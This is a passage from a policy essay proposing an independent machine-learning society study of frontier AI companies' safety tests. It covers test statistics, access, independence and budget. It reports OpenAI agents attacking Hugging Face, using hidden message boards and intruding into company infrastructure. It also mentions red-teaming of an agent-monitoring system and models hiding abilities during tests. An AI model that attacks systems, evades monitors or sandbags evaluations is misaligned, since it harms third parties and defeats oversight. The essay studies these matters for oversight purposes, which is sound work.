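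METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has estimated that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measured capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes similar uncertainty about efficiency. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but these estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Unlike the physicists of 1987, who argued about which numbers to put into their formulas, AI researchers are still arguing about which formulas to use. A society that asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe would therefore mostly collect opinions.

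Yet the reactor group of 1975 managed without a complete theory. It could correct the estimate of cancer deaths because both sides accepted the method of adding up radiation doses. Ordinary statistics could serve as the shared method for AI. Researchers can use statistics to judge how reliable a test of a model is, even though they can't use them to predict how dangerous the model is.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded, describes one such test. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the company compares their success rates. Suppose that 20 percent would succeed unaided and 30 percent with the model. If each group has 50 people, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is:

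√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.09

By the usual standard of statistical significance, the trial would detect an increase of 0.10 from the model's help only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the company would need about 290 people in each group.

A clean test record also has limits. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs, the true rate of harmful behavior could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, or about 3,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which is doubtful now that models often recognize tests. A study group could examine this assumption by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the company's testers found it.

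A machine learning society could also check whether a company's published safety argument follows from its evidence. METR already does this for Anthropic. Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR tried to mark everywhere its conclusions depended on evidence readers could not see.

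Judging an argument is different from judging the decision it supports. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, for example, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision about a later model.

Outsiders might also answer a third question, how much of its computing a company uses to make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and that auditors check the logs. They estimate that this could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share from 66 to 20 percent, a change that such an audit could easily confirm. It would be harder to agree on which research counts as improving capabilities.

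### Access to what companies know

Outsiders have been wrong even about basic quantities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate how much computing goes into the company's models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer.

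Secrecy made lasers look weaker than they were in 1987, while here it made powerful models seem to need more computing power to train than they did. That could mislead anyone planning to control AI by watching the largest computing centers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that smaller, unmonitored centers might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that Anthropic had described most of its models but not all, so the strongest might have used more computing power, which nobody outside the company could confirm or rule out.

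The closest recent equivalent to the physicists' classified briefings is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

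OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR wrote that, except where it said so, OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions.

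The APS had more freedom than METR to choose its question but had to wait nearly seven months for clearance. METR published 28 days after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

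METR had proposed a broader investigation the day before it signed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to find out whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the company's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

The White House accord may give a society another way to get evidence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the September agreement as a voluntary one on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company chooses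 and pays its own auditor, so the audits can't replace an independent study. They could still provide evidence for one if the contracts let auditors share their working papers. A society would have to request that permission before the companies sign the contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further through legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for it, which include evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators would see far more than visitors do in six days. These proposals rely on auditors, investigators or resident evaluators, and none depends on a professional society.

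### Independence

The 1987 study group had closer ties to weapons work than its list of affiliations suggests. According to CHSTM's *Benjamin Wilson (Harvard University)*, a summary of Wilson's historical research, Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes advised the Institute for Defense Analyses in the early 1960s on using lasers against ballistic missiles. Two decades later, Bloembergen co-chaired the APS study and Townes reviewed it. The APS wanted people who understood the weapons, and most such people had worked for the Pentagon.

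A machine learning society would face the same shortage, but its experts would have more money at stake. A physicist at a weapons laboratory could lose a research program if lasers fell out of favor. Many employees of frontier AI companies own shares in their employer, so a damaging report could cost them a large part of their savings. University researchers may also depend on the companies for grants, computing power or their next job.

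Employees could also lose their jobs over what they tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' explanations. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

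OpenAI has not been more specific, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either account would worry a study group that wanted company employees as members. Those employees need clearer rules about what they may share if OpenAI is right, and protection from their employers if the researchers are right. The company could provide both in a written agreement signed before the first meeting.

Excluding company employees would avoid the problem, but the study would lose many of the people who know how the tests work in practice. Wood and Canavan had some reason to complain in 1987 that the senior reviewers no longer worked on the technology.

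Independent evaluators have the subtler problem of needing companies to invite them back. METR takes no payment for its assessments but used about $400,000 of free credits during its six days at OpenAI. It disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. A study group that disbands after publishing does not need another invitation, which is a good reason to give the work to a temporary group and a reason for caution about permanent panels.

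### Speed

The APS commissioned the directed-energy study on 20 November 1983, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Finding Aid to the Records of the American Physical Society* (2004). The APS released the report 1,250 days later. An AI study that took as long and came out in early December 2026 would have begun in July 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude 2. Even on the reactor group's 18-month schedule, it would have begun in June 2025.

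Companies now replace their models much faster than that. METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by late November OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's loss curve includes internal models from August, September and November, none of which it has released. At the doubling time of four to seven months that Reuters reported, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle grows this much during a study:

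41 months: 58 to 1,200 times

9 months: 2.4 to 4.8 times

A slow study is less of a problem if it examines methods, because its findings can still apply to newer models. For example, a trial with 50 people in each group is too small to detect a ten-point effect whichever model the company is testing. Much of the delay to the 1987 report came from finding members and getting the text cleared, and a society could shorten both steps by settling the terms beforehand.

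Outsiders can learn a lot in a few weeks. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But haste caused mistakes at Hugging Face, where the investigators first took a label in the agents' messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

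A standing panel could keep its members and access agreements in place and issue a dated update after each major release. But it would need the companies' continuing goodwill, and its reviewers would have less time for each update. A temporary group could get most of the benefit by writing one main report on the tests and updating the results for a year before disbanding.

### Whether the experts could agree

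Forecasts vary widely. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. The milestones differ, and the experts answered earlier, in the spring, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

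People who expect rapid progress also disagree with each other. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* disputed Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 and predicted that events would clearly refute it by mid-2027. It added that public evidence might come late if companies kept their strongest systems private.

The physicists on the 1987 study disagreed widely about missile defense, but they could all sign the report because it did not say whether the country should build such a system. Likewise, a balanced group could not honestly agree on when AI will become dangerous, but a member who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 can agree that a trial was too small.

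Agreement can also hide useful information. Petras Avizonis had serious doubts about the estimate of "a decade or more", but readers learned of them from a newspaper. A signed note beside the estimate would have shown which conclusion was weakest. Full dissenting chapters would be riskier, because reporters could write that the experts were divided and officials could choose the chapter they liked. A reasonable compromise would be to require agreement on the measurements but allow short signed notes on what they mean, in which each author names the assumption behind the disagreement.

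### One plausible study

Suppose ACM authorized a study and asked AAAI to help choose its members. The study's charge might be to examine one published safety argument from each of three frontier AI companies and determine how reliable the underlying tests are and whether the conclusion follows from the results.

The group would repeat a sample of the tests with different testers, calculate the smallest effect each test could have detected, and try to find out whether a model could hide an ability during testing. It would reanalyze the companies' data rather than run new trials with human novices, which would take too long.

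The study's charge would exclude the probability of a catastrophe, forecasts of when AI will reach human ability, and whether a company should have released a model. These exclusions would have to appear in the summary next to the main finding, because some journalists overlooked those in the 1987 report.

A study group of fourteen would be enough. Six members could be machine learning researchers from universities, and two could come from frontier AI companies, though they would take no part in judging their own employers. The other six could be a statistician, a specialist in clinical trials, a biosecurity expert, two computer security engineers and an engineer who has reviewed safety arguments for aircraft or reactors. Neither co-chair would own shares in an AI company or receive funding from one.

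The two foundations that supported the 1987 study gave $400,000 between them, or about $1.2 million in today's money. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days, so an AI study would need a larger budget. The following figures are rough assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director and four technical staff for a year | 5 × $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Members' time | 14 people × 40 days × $1,500 | $840,000 |
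| Computing and use of models, at list prices | Lump sum | $1,000,000 |
| Secure workspace, travel and legal advice | Lump sum | $500,000 |
| Review, corrections and updates | Lump sum | $300,000 |
| Total | | $4,140,000 |

That is about three and a half times the 1987 grants after inflation, but only 6 percent of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026. The society should pay for its computing instead of accepting credits. It should also find several funders, since some foundations that support AI safety have strong views on policy.

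The access agreement would matter more than the budget. Each company would let the group see the test data, the instructions to testers, and failed or abandoned versions of the tests. The company would have 21 days to check the draft and could remove only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The group would mark every cut, and a lawyer both sides had agreed on in advance would settle disputes. If a company missed the deadline, the group could publish. If a company refused to take part, the group would assess its published evidence and list what it had asked to see.

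The companies would want assurances about security too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The study group should keep confidential data on isolated machines at the companies' offices and take away only what it needs for the report.

The review committee would have six members who had not supervised the study. At least two would be currently working on such tests, and one would be a known skeptic of the companies' critics. A separate person would check every number in the summary against the chapters, which would have caught the chemical-laser error of 1987. The companies could comment on the report's substance as well as on secrets, and the society would print their comments with the report.

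| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Before authorization | Raise the money and sign access agreements |
| Month 1 | Appoint the members and publish the charge |
| Months 2–5 | Examine the data and repeat the tests |
| Month 6 | Write the draft |
| Month 7 | Send it to the reviewers and the companies at the same time |
| Month 8 | Revise the text and check the summary |
| Month 9 | Release the report and the companies' comments |
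| Months 15 and 21 | Publish dated updates, then disband |

The schedule is tight, and a dispute over access could easily delay the study. If the group fell behind, it should drop one of the three companies and keep the release date.

For 60 days after the release, anyone could submit a correction, and the group would have 30 days to reply. The journal version would print serious criticisms alongside the replies. Canavan had to wait until November 1987 to see such an exchange in *Physics Today*. The group would keep a public list of errors that changed a number. If an error changed a finding, the group would put a notice on the first page and withdraw only the affected chapter. That would avoid a repeat of 2022, when errors in one section led the APS to withdraw a whole study.

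Under the last rule, ACM would issue no policy statements on the subject for 30 days after the release. It would publish any later statement separately and identify which claims went beyond the study. Richard Wilson's six months would be too long, since a new model may arrive sooner. Members could give their own opinions at any time. One of METR's investigators did this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in the same week as the official findings. The post calls the attack a major warning shot and states that the opinions are personal. METR's report also included an opinion, praising OpenAI's cooperation as an excellent precedent, but a study group should leave such compliments to individuals.

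### Objections

Critics of frontier AI companies might fear that a study would delay action. The 1987 finding that nobody knew enough gave Congress a reason to wait, and waiting meant not deploying the weapons. AI companies, however, are already training and selling models, and could continue while officials waited for the study. The society could limit this danger by announcing a release date at the start and keeping to it. It could also remind officials that they regularly make decisions before the evidence is complete, and that the study's charge does not require them to stop.

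False reassurance is harder to prevent. If the group found that a company's biological test was reliable, the company could advertise the result as proof that its model was safe. The reactor group had this problem with its finding about "short-range concern", which was easy to quote without the accompanying doubts. The AI group could phrase each finding as a limit, for example that a trial would probably have missed any increase in success smaller than 15 percentage points. It could also name the model version and a date after which readers should no longer rely on the result. Some people would still quote only the favorable part of a finding, but the limit would be in the same sentence.

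Other bodies already do some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, which compared evidence from several companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. A society's study would give the companies less generous terms, and it could examine METR's own methods, which METR can't do independently.

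But such a study would also compete with METR for people. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough. If the society recruited the same few dozen specialists, the country would get another report but fewer evaluations. This design therefore draws eight of the fourteen members from outside machine learning or from the companies, and has the group check existing tests instead of inventing its own.
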